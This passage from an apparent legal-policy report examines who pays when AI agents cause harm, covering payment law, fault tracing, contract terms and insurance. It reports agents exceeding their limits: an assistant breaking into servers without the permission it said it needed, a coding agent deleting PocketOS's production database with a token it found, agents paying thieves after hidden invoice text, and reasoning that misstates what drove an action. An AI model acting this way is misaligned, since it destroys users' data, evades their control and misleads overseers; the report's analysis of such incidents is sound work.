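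- the bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders;
- the procedure was commercially reasonable, given the customer's size and usual payments and what similar banks do;
- the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instruction from the customer that restricted which orders it could accept.

An agent that logs in with an American workshop's credentials would normally pass the security procedure, so the workshop would probably bear the loss even if a court found that it had never authorised the payment.

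*N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, reproduced by Public.Law, gives the customer one exception. The bank cannot keep the money if the customer proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone the customer had entrusted with payments, anyone who had got into the customer's payment systems, or anyone who had obtained security information from a source the customer controlled. The customer's fault is irrelevant. This exception protects businesses when the leak was at the bank. A thief who takes control of the workshop's agent has arguably gained access to the workshop's own payment system, so the exception would probably not apply.

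The rule on recorded instructions is more useful to a business that plans ahead. If the workshop had instructed its bank to accept transfers only to listed accounts, and that instruction was consistent with its agreement with the bank, the bank could not rely on the security procedure rule to enforce a payment to the thief. The same restriction in the agent's own instructions would have no effect on the bank, which never sees them.

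#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Ashurst explains that the EU's current payment services directive, PSD2, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. Banks and business customers can agree to drop some of the directive's protections, including the rule that the bank must prove authorisation.

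The workshop would argue that it consented to pay its supplier, not the thief. Its bank would reply that the workshop had given the agent general permission to send orders, and that the money went to the account named in this order. The bank's argument has some support in EU law, which generally treats a transfer as authorised when a criminal talks a person into making it, since the person did order it.

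PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone, and be told the amount and the payee. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, it is unclear whether an agent's payment authenticates the customer or only the agent's delegated authority. The owner might have stopped the transfer if she had received a message on her phone naming the new account, but the second check would not have protected her if she had given the agent the means to confirm payments itself.

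New EU rules will soon replace PSD2. A final vote on the Payment Services Regulation is due on 14 December 2026, and most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Banks will have to refund consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. That rule would not help the workshop, because it is a business and the thief posed as a supplier. It is also uncertain whether the rule would help a consumer if a fake bank message deceived only their agent.

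Another part of the reform looks more promising. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that when a fraudster "initiates or changes a transaction", the payment will be treated as unauthorised and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount. Someone who takes over an agent and redirects its payment has arguably done this. Banks will probably answer that the rule covers orders that criminals send or alter themselves, not orders from a customer's own software that was misled before it contacted the bank.

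Card payments that a merchant initiates, such as a monthly subscription charge, do not always need strong authentication. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, concludes from the draft regulation that a purchase is not a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) if the customer asked an agent to make it, because the customer triggered the payment. Only a payment made under a standing permission that the customer gives to the merchant itself would qualify. On this reading, a company cannot remove the customer's chance to see the payee by labelling an agent's purchase as merchant-initiated.

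The agent's provider might count as a payment initiation service, a business that sends payment orders on a customer's behalf. It would then need a licence and, under PSD2, would have to compensate the customer's bank for unauthorised payments for which it was responsible. The workshop could get its refund from the bank, and the bank would have to argue with the provider about the hidden text. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority published guidance in November 2026 telling firms to work out which of their agents' activities need authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

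The UK also has more generous rules for people tricked into sending money to criminals. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most such victims, including very small businesses, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat deceived agents similarly, though they have not yet given guidance. This approach is attractive because the bank that opened the thief's account would share the cost. But the scheme was written for deceived people, and RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* points out that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI.

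#### What card networks' rules change

Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance on payments by AI agents in 2026. Visa requires a company that offers such payments to register with the network. According to Goodwin, the company must also verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep detailed records of each transaction.

These duties apply to the provider, the party most able to meet them. They also produce the evidence that a deceived customer needs, because the records should show what the owner asked for and which account the agent paid. If the agent had a clear instruction to pay only known suppliers but the provider's controls allowed a payment to a new one, a breach of Visa's rules would be good evidence that the provider had been careless.

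The rules do not determine whether the customer or the provider bears the loss. A provider that follows them will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for breach of contract. The rules also do not cover the workshop's payment, because its agent paid by bank transfer.

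## How is fault traced among several companies?

A cheesemaker rents a room in a cold store. The company that runs the store has put an AI agent in charge of the refrigeration and told it to cut the electricity bill as far as it can. The agent's provider built it on another company's language model and connected it to a third company's tool, which reads the temperature sensors and switches the compressors on and off. One night in July, the agent turns off the cooling while power is expensive and leaves it off for nine hours, and €100,000 worth of cheese spoils.

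The tool may have passed on an old temperature reading. The provider may have set no minimum level of cooling. The model may have failed to follow a limit in its instructions, or the cold store may never have told the agent what was in the room. More than one of these may be true.

To win in negligence, the cheesemaker has to prove duty, breach and causation separately against each company it sues. Showing that someone in the chain must have been careless is not enough. The cheese is property, so the restrictions on claims for purely financial loss do not apply. But apart from the spoiled cheese itself, the defendants hold nearly all the evidence. The provider has the agent's logs and standing instructions, the tool supplier has the sensor data, and the model developer has its test results.

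American courts have occasionally helped claimants in this position. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell who had hurt him. California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one hit a man. The same court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The cheesemaker resembles the patient, but courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* beyond medical cases. *Summers* would help only if the cheesemaker proved that every company it sued had been careless.

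The cheesemaker therefore needs the records. American and English courts can order defendants to hand over relevant documents, but the EU's disclosure rules for defective products do not cover goods used only for business. The cheesemaker should also act quickly, because the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, even for high-risk systems, while a negligence claim can often begin years after the loss. A letter demanding that each company preserve its records makes a later deletion much harder to explain.

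### What each record can prove

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | Provider | What the agent asked each tool to do, and what came back | Calls missing from the log; the reason for a call |
| Versions of the model and instructions | Model developer, provider | Which software was running that night | How that version tends to behave, unless someone can still run it |
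| Permissions | Deployer, provider | What the agent was able to do | What it did |
| Approvals | Provider or deployer | That someone's account approved a step | What that person understood |
| Written reasoning | Provider, model developer | Which facts and instructions the model mentioned | What drove the action |
| Outside records, such as a separate thermometer | Deployer or an unconnected company | What happened, and when | Why it happened |

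The tool log is usually the best starting point. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' actions, recommends recording which tool the agent selected, the values it sent, the result it received and how that result affected later steps. If the log shows that the tool reported 4°C at 2 a.m. while a separate thermometer in the room read 9°C, the tool supplier may be at fault. If the tool correctly reported 9°C and the agent left the cooling off, the provider or the model developer may be at fault instead.

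*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which examines agents in regulated finance, found that most agent software keeps logs good enough for fixing bugs. But without extra engineering, none of the software recorded each decision well enough to give a rejected credit applicant the legally required reasons.

An agent's log of its own actions also needs to be checked against another record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent emails an attachment to an outside address, and its log records that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The server's log is complete for that period and contains no such permission, so the firm's claim is false. The firm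 lost the server's log for another email while moving its data, and Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether that email complied with the policy.

Digital signatures on an agent's log can reveal that someone altered an entry, but not that the agent failed to record an action. To find a missing entry, an expert has to compare the log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries.

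Examining the agent's permissions can make much of this tracing unnecessary. If the provider let the agent switch off every compressor with no time limit, the cheesemaker can argue that this was careless whatever the model did that night. A fixed minimum level of cooling would have saved the cheese whether the cause was an old sensor reading or a model that didn't follow its instructions.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

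Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Alice's assistant, for example, wrote that its next step needed her permission and then broke into the servers without asking. Lawyers will be tempted to read such text as a confession. Researchers can partly test whether it reflects what drove the action.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that the user supposedly preferred. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A claimant should therefore ask for the full reasoning rather than rely on the explanation the agent gave its user.

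Answering exam questions is very different from running a cold store. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents that played poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its stated decision in only 0.7% of its moves, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. The stated decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning before them. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, the model stated the right rule and plausible numbers, then chose an action that broke the rule. Nearly all of these errors were too cautious, unlike the assistant's break-in. If the refrigeration agent wrote "switch off until six", that is good evidence of what it was about to do, but the reasoning before it is weaker evidence of why.

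Written reasoning can still influence what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes tests in which two small open models had to handle files, some of which were locked. When the researchers replaced the agents' reasoning with text that contradicted the facts, the agents' actions tended to follow the replacement. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier studies that may explain the mixed results. Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, but a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

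This evidence may also become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, partly because they can do more without writing anything down. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

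#### What a court could do with it

Expert witnesses will disagree even about how reliable a model's reasoning is. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods of judging acknowledgement to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first, at 98.9%, while another ranked it seventh, at 68.3%. American federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, and here two honest experts could give very different figures. A judge should at least require each expert to explain what they counted as an acknowledgement.

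The agent's text can be useful evidence even if it isn't faithful. Suppose the agent wrote that the room must stay below 5°C, which matches the cold store's instructions. The limit evidently reached the model, so the provider can hardly blame the cold store for not mentioning it. Because the agent wrote the sentence before it acted, the cheesemaker can also ask why the provider had no software watching for conflicts between the agent's text and its actions. An omission is much weaker evidence, because the old sensor reading may still have mattered even if the text never mentions it. The hints in Young's test, for example, changed answers without appearing in the reasoning.

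A better way to test causation is to rerun the same version of the agent, changing one thing at a time. Because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, an expert would need many of them. If the agent leaves the cooling off in 90 of 100 runs with the old reading, and in 3 of 100 with the correct one, the old reading probably caused the loss. This test works only if the provider kept the exact instructions and the model developer still has that version of the model.

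### How courts divide the loss

Suppose the reruns point to the old reading and clear the model developer. The court finds the provider 50% responsible because it set no minimum cooling, the tool supplier 30% because of the old reading, and the cold store 20% because it never told the agent what was in the room. The provider is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

Under joint and several liability, each company that is legally responsible for the same loss owes the victim all of it. The cheesemaker can collect €100,000 from the tool supplier alone. The tool supplier can then claim contribution, which means the others reimburse it for their shares. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share.

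| | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (50%, insolvent) pays | €0 | €0 |
| Tool supplier (30%) pays | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Cold store (20%) pays | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Cheesemaker receives | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Cheesemaker loses | €0 | €50,000 |

The first column assumes that the court divides the bankrupt provider's €50,000 between the other two companies in the ratio of their fault, 30 to 20. Without that division, if the cheesemaker had collected everything from the tool supplier, the supplier could recover only €20,000 from the cold store and would bear the remaining €80,000.

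English law generally makes companies that cause the same indivisible damage jointly liable, and lets the one that pays recover a "just and equitable" contribution from the rest. Singapore has similar rules, and the EU's Product Liability Directive also provides for joint liability. In the US, the rules vary by state. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole loss only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%, so the tool supplier would pay €30,000. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as the cheese, but not for pain and suffering.

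The victim's own fault can also reduce or eliminate the award. If the cheesemaker had ignored a temperature alert on its phone and was 20% responsible, most courts would cut the award to €80,000 before dividing liability among the companies. Many American states give nothing to a claimant who was more than half to blame, and in a few states any fault can defeat the claim.

Joint liability helps victims when software is hard to investigate, because a victim needs to prove its case against only one solvent company. The companies that hold the logs then argue among themselves about each one's share of the fault. Under proportionate liability, the victim's recovery depends on those shares, which the records may not support. The main objection to joint liability is that a company with a small share of the fault can end up paying most of the damages because it is rich. Large model developers would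 be obvious targets, although the victim would still have to prove that they were at fault.

### Agents that cause harm only together

Now suppose nothing malfunctions. The cheese keeps for four hours without cooling. The energy agent pauses the compressors for two hours, a maintenance agent from another company stops them for two more to clean them, and the electricity supplier's agent then cuts the power for two hours to relieve the grid. The cheese goes six hours without cooling and spoils, though any one of these pauses would have been harmless.

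Causation is simple on these numbers, because the cheese would have survived if any one agent had skipped its pause. Carelessness is harder to show, because each company can reply that a two-hour pause is safe and that it did not know about the other two. If the cheese could survive only three hours, causation would also be difficult, since each company could argue that the other two pauses would have ruined the cheese anyway.

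Fault is harder to trace in systems that let one agent recruit others. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a coordinating agent that divides up a task and passes the parts to agents from other companies, without a human choosing the combination. Product liability rules for companies that supply or assemble components presuppose that someone picked the components beforehand, and rules that make an employer answer for its staff presuppose that someone authorised the work. A court could treat the companies as joint wrongdoers, but it would need a record of what passed between the agents, and most systems do not keep one.

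Srinivasan also finds a gap in California's AB 316, which bars companies from blaming an AI's autonomy. When three companies' agents interact, the statute does not specify which company loses that defence. Arguably all three do, because each developed or used AI, but it is unclear whether a company "uses" an outside agent that its own agent recruited without asking. Even a company that loses the defence can still blame the other companies.

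She proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Legislators would then choose among joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption seems the most useful for a victim with no access to the logs, because it identifies one defendant at the start. It also puts pressure on that developer, which can refuse to work with agents that keep no records. The presumption would not help in the cold store if the three agents had never been in contact, because none of them would have been coordinating the others.

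Existing negligence law may cover some of these cases. Gabison and Xian suggest that a business that carelessly chooses an unsuitable agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses other agents badly, the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. The cold store could face such a claim if it let three agents control the same compressors and assigned nobody to check their combined schedule.

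### Licence plates for agents

A log entry is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent made it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for identifying and controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 9 September with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Organisations following the standards would keep an inventory of every agent on their systems, verify who built and who operates each one, monitor the agents as they work, and be able to cut off their access at any time.

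In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares the idea to licence plates and car insurance, which let "the person you just rear-ended" find out who is responsible. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The bill would do less than Gottheimer's comparison suggests, as his office describes no insurance requirement and no rule on who pays for harm.

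In the cold store example, the cheesemaker could use a reliable identifier to find out which companies' agents had stopped the compressors. Like a licence plate, the identifier would not establish who had been careless. It would help least against an agent that breaks in from outside, unless every system the agent contacted turned away agents that did not present an identifier.

### Two schemes for allocating responsibility

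*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, proposes tying liability to how much control the user has. It sorts agents into five levels, from simple tools that a person closely supervises to agents that pursue open-ended goals almost alone. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more at the higher ones. The idea of tying liability to control comes from British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it when the car drives itself.

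A court would struggle to decide where one level ends and the next begins. In the paper's summary, responsibility begins to move at level 3, but in its main text, users are still in charge at level 3 and responsibility moves at level 4. Interface acknowledges that nobody can reliably measure autonomy, and that no authority approves agents, whereas British regulators approve self-driving cars before use. An agent's level can also change during a task. Alice's assistant was supposed to ask before sensitive steps, which suggests a middle level, but it acted like a level 5 agent when it broke into the servers.

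The scheme is also of limited use in the cheesemaker's case, because Interface groups the companies that build the model, the agent and its supporting software together as "developers" and would often hold them jointly responsible. This makes them easier to sue, but it does not help a court divide the loss between the provider and the tool supplier. The levels are more useful as a reminder to ask what the user could realistically have controlled. Interface warns against excusing users altogether, since people might then choose the most autonomous agents to avoid liability.

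Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" approach is meant to divide fault along the whole chain. A court would look at the AI's safety design, how it pursues goals (as a substitute for evidence of intent), and how it predicts outcomes (as a substitute for foresight). The court would then draw a graph linking the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use it to trace responsibility back to human choices.

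Courts could already use such a graph as an expert's exhibit. For the cold store, it would link the old reading to the tool supplier, the missing minimum to the provider, and the vague instruction to the cold store. The judge made similar links when dividing the fault 50/30/20. But the links would be only as reliable as the logs, and a judge or jury would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. The substitute for intent is the most doubtful part, because an agent's pursuit of a goal does not prove what anyone at the company wanted, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates.

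Mukherjee and Chang are less optimistic in another paper, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). They argue that human and AI contributions can become so entangled that nobody can separate them, and that tort law should then replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability. The two positions are compatible if courts use the graph where good records exist and strict or no-fault liability where they do not. A company might then prefer to keep poor records if it expected the second rule to cost it less, so the choice of rule would have to depend on whether the company had kept the logs it should have.

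## Can contracts and insurance shift the loss?

The companies behind the cold store's agent could have settled much of their dispute by contract before the cheese spoiled. They could have agreed which of them would pay for losses caused by an outdated temperature reading, or capped what each owed the others. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, could have moved the whole loss to one company. Large businesses negotiate such terms, but consumers and small businesses usually click to accept the provider's standard terms, which leave most of the risk with the customer.

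### The terms customers accept

Under the agent section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent and are responsible for what it does. They must also supervise it in a way that suits the task, monitor their accounts and promptly report any payment errors to their bank. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not work as intended. The business agreement of xAI, developer of the Grok models, holds customers responsible for everything they or their permitted users do in their accounts.

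OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses make no exception for an agent that exceeds its instructions or obeys a thief, but their wording leaves some room for argument. OpenAI's clause refers to what agents do "on your behalf", and Alice could argue that an agent she had told to ask first was not acting on her behalf when it broke into a cloud company. Anthropic defines actions as steps its software takes for users based on their inputs. A victim of prompt injection could argue that the payment was based on the thief's input instead. Courts often read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, by providing that neither side counts as the drafter.

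The terms also limit what a customer can recover. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to consumers in most of the world, and its *Europe Terms of Use* apply to those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Business customers sign a separate agreement. The table uses the May 2025 version of that agreement. OpenAI has since updated it, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that the cap is still twelve months' payments.

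| Customer | Most the customer can recover | Indemnity from the provider | Indemnity from the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI consumer outside Europe | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None | None, unless the user is a business or organisation |
| OpenAI consumer in Europe | No fixed cap | None | None, unless the user is a business or organisation |
| OpenAI business | Twelve months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Intellectual property claims | Claims about the customer's applications, content or breach of the agreement |
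| Anthropic consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims related to the user's use of the service, including the agent's actions |
| Anthropic business | Twelve months' fees, even for negligence | Intellectual property claims | Claims about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much money the agent lost. For features offered to businesses as a trial or preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Companies often release new agent features as previews, so the least proven software can have the lowest cap.

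The indemnities are similarly one-sided. Anthropic and OpenAI will defend a business customer against a claim that the model's output infringes someone's copyright, but not against a claim that an agent deleted a stranger's files. Under the OpenAI agreement, the liability cap doesn't apply to either side's indemnity. If a travel company builds a booking agent on OpenAI's model and a hotel sues OpenAI over something the agent did, the travel company might have to cover OpenAI's entire liability. But if the model itself was faulty, the cap would normally limit what OpenAI owes the travel company to a year's payments.

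Customers bear much of the security risk too. Anthropic's business customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, which would seem to include the actions of an agent that a thief has deceived. OpenAI promises its business customers that it will follow its published security measures. If it breaks that promise, the customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but the twelve-month cap still applies. An attack using hidden text in an invoice would not necessarily involve a breach of those measures, because the thief never has to enter OpenAI's servers.

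### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which its customers relied on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the data.

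PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses but that also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

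The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its safety rules. Crane calls this a confession, but Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The agent also wrote the explanation after the deletion, so the deletion command and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence.

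#### What the companies said

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane publicly that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But another customer had lost a volume to the same command on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Only deletions made through Railway's website could be undone within 48 hours.

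Railway eventually recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour window to commands sent by software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. But its customers cannot count on similar help after other accidents. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone who had erased a database with a different command asked for the same recovery. They were told that Railway keeps snapshots in case a customer deletes a whole volume, and that theirs was a very different scenario.

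Crane's post quotes Cursor's documentation, which described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions that might destroy a production environment. The post quotes no response to the incident from Cursor or Anthropic.

#### What PocketOS could claim

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. Suppose PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month under terms like those Anthropic offers businesses. The terms would cap Cursor's liability at $2,400 and exclude lost data, lost profits and lost business. PocketOS might recover some of its subscription fees but nothing for the weeks of repair work that Crane expected.

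Cursor's statements about guardrails are a better basis for a claim. OpenAI promises its business customers that its services will broadly match their documentation. If Cursor made a similar promise, PocketOS could argue that the guardrails did not work as described. Cursor would reply that "can stop" is not a promise to stop every deletion. Even if PocketOS won, a liability cap might limit its damages unless it proved fraud or, in many places, gross negligence (an extreme lack of care).

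PocketOS could argue that a careful host in Railway's position would limit what each token can do and keep backups somewhere else. Railway could point to its documentation, and to PocketOS's decisions to keep a token where an agent could find it and to have no recent backup elsewhere. PocketOS apparently used Claude only through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic and would have to sue it in negligence over a mostly financial loss.

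The car rental businesses had not agreed to Cursor's terms, so any liability cap in those terms would not apply to their claims. They too would struggle to recover purely financial losses in negligence. Their contracts with PocketOS offer a more direct claim, but PocketOS may have capped its own liability and, as a small company, may not have the money to pay.

### What a contract cannot exclude

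Company Y's terms do not bind the cloud company that Alice's assistant broke into, but they can affect who ends up paying. Under an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, Y could compensate the cloud company and then demand that Alice reimburse it.

Providers can also bring third parties under contract. For example, shops that supply product data to OpenAI accept its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cap OpenAI's liability to them at $1,000.

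#### Consumers

In the EU and the UK, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. A UK business also cannot exclude its duty to perform a consumer service with reasonable care. If software damages a consumer's other files in a way that reasonable care would have prevented, the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the business that supplied it to repair the damage or pay compensation. A term requiring Alice to pay for a break-in that she neither wanted nor could have stopped would be an obvious candidate for being unfair.

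OpenAI's terms reflect these laws. The company promises European consumers reasonable skill and care, accepts liability for foreseeable loss and lets them sue in their local courts. Elsewhere, consumers who do not opt out within 30 days cannot join a class action and must take most disputes to private arbitration, with an exception for small claims. Arbitration also leaves later victims with fewer public rulings about agents to cite.

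The EU's Product Liability Directive prevents a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The father whose agent deleted the family photographs could therefore claim compensation regardless of the terms he had accepted. PocketOS could not, because the Directive does not cover data used for business. In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would void terms that waive rights under it or unreasonably limit liability, though courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable.

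#### Businesses

Businesses get less protection than consumers. Irish law lets a provider exclude the implied promise of due care when it sells services to another business. The bicycle workshop that lost €4,800 to a false invoice might therefore recover only the price of a year's subscription, even on its strongest claim.

English law is stricter. A business that limits its liability for negligence must show that the limit is reasonable, and cannot limit it at all for death or personal injury. When the limit is a fixed sum, courts consider whether the business had the resources to pay more and could have bought insurance. If insurers refused to cover agents, a provider would find it easier to justify a low limit. A British customer may first have to show that English law applies, because OpenAI's European terms specify Californian law for business users and Anthropic's specify Irish law.

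Californian law does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. But careless design is not wilful injury, so the ruling would rarely help a deployer whose agent malfunctioned.

### Are the disclaimers fair?

Providers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. The customer chooses the task and the permissions, and knows how much harm a mistake would do. One customer might use a $20 subscription to sort recipes while another uses the same subscription to manage company accounts, and the provider cannot see which files have no backup. If its liability were unlimited, the provider would have to charge the first customer for the second one's risk, or refuse risky uses entirely. Anthropic tells consumers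 that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits.

That argument is strongest when the customer can understand and control the risk. PocketOS could have kept a separate backup, and most software companies know they should. But Crane says he did not know the token could delete anything, and he could not have tested how often Claude searches unrelated files for passwords. Anthropic and Cursor were in a much better position to test that.

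Some of the duties in the terms are also unrealistic. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Nobody can check a nine-second deletion before it happens unless the software pauses for approval, and the provider decides whether to build in that pause.

IMDA's group warned that, if the market allocates risk, consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of it. It suggested studying simpler dispute procedures and legal presumptions in their favour. A more modest change would tie the liability cap to what each side controls. The customer would bear losses from permissions it knowingly granted, and a higher cap would apply when the agent ignored a clear limit or a promised safeguard failed. Courts would still have to decide which had happened, and fault is difficult to trace.

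### Which insurance policy would pay?

A deployer that cannot recover its losses from its provider may turn to its insurer. Few existing policies mention agents, and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over them may already be forming.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible claim | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's injuries and property damage | The cheesemaker's claim against the cold store | Whether lost data or money counts as property damage |
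| Errors and omissions | Customers' losses from a faulty professional or technology service | The car rental businesses' claims against PocketOS | Whether the agent's work was part of the insured service |
| Cyber | Costs of a security breach, often including restoring data | PocketOS's own repair costs | Whether an agent with a valid token caused a "breach" |
| Crime | Money stolen through fraud | The workshop's €4,800 | Whether the thief had to deceive an employee |

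Coverage depends on the policy's wording. Some cyber policies cover accidental system failures, while others cover only losses caused by an attack. If PocketOS had the second kind, its insurer could argue that nobody attacked it. A crime policy that covers an employee tricked into sending money may not cover an agent tricked in the same way.

#### The AI exclusions of 2026

Insurers call a policy "silent" when it neither includes nor excludes a risk. A silent policy may cover an agent's mistake, since an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. But the silence also makes litigation more likely. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that it could leave cyber, errors and omissions, and third-party claims in dispute.

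Some insurers are removing the doubt by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An agent built on a language model would probably fall within them, because the model generates the text or code that starts each action. By August, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk more widely, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, often without customers checking their cover.

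A broad AI exclusion can remove cover for ordinary accidents. If an agent plans a delivery route and the driver hits a cyclist, an insurer might argue that the injury arose from AI. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that such wording could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle has an interest in the matter because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the cyclist example suggests that he is right.

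A deployer can also lose cover because of timing. Errors and omissions policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, not mistakes made during that time. If an agent gives bad advice in October, the insurer adds an exclusion in January and the customer sues in March, the deployer may have no cover. It can often protect itself by notifying the insurer of the mistake before the policy renews.

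#### Policies written for agents

A few companies now sell insurance for AI. Armilla, which works with insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This condition can exclude a loss the deployer most wants covered. For example, if a sales agent was 95% accurate when Armilla assessed it and still is, the policy may not pay for an expensive mistake among the other 5%.

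The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Such a system might have stopped the deletion command at PocketOS. Harbor would have a financial reason to make its blocking work, because it would pay for losses from the actions it failed to block.

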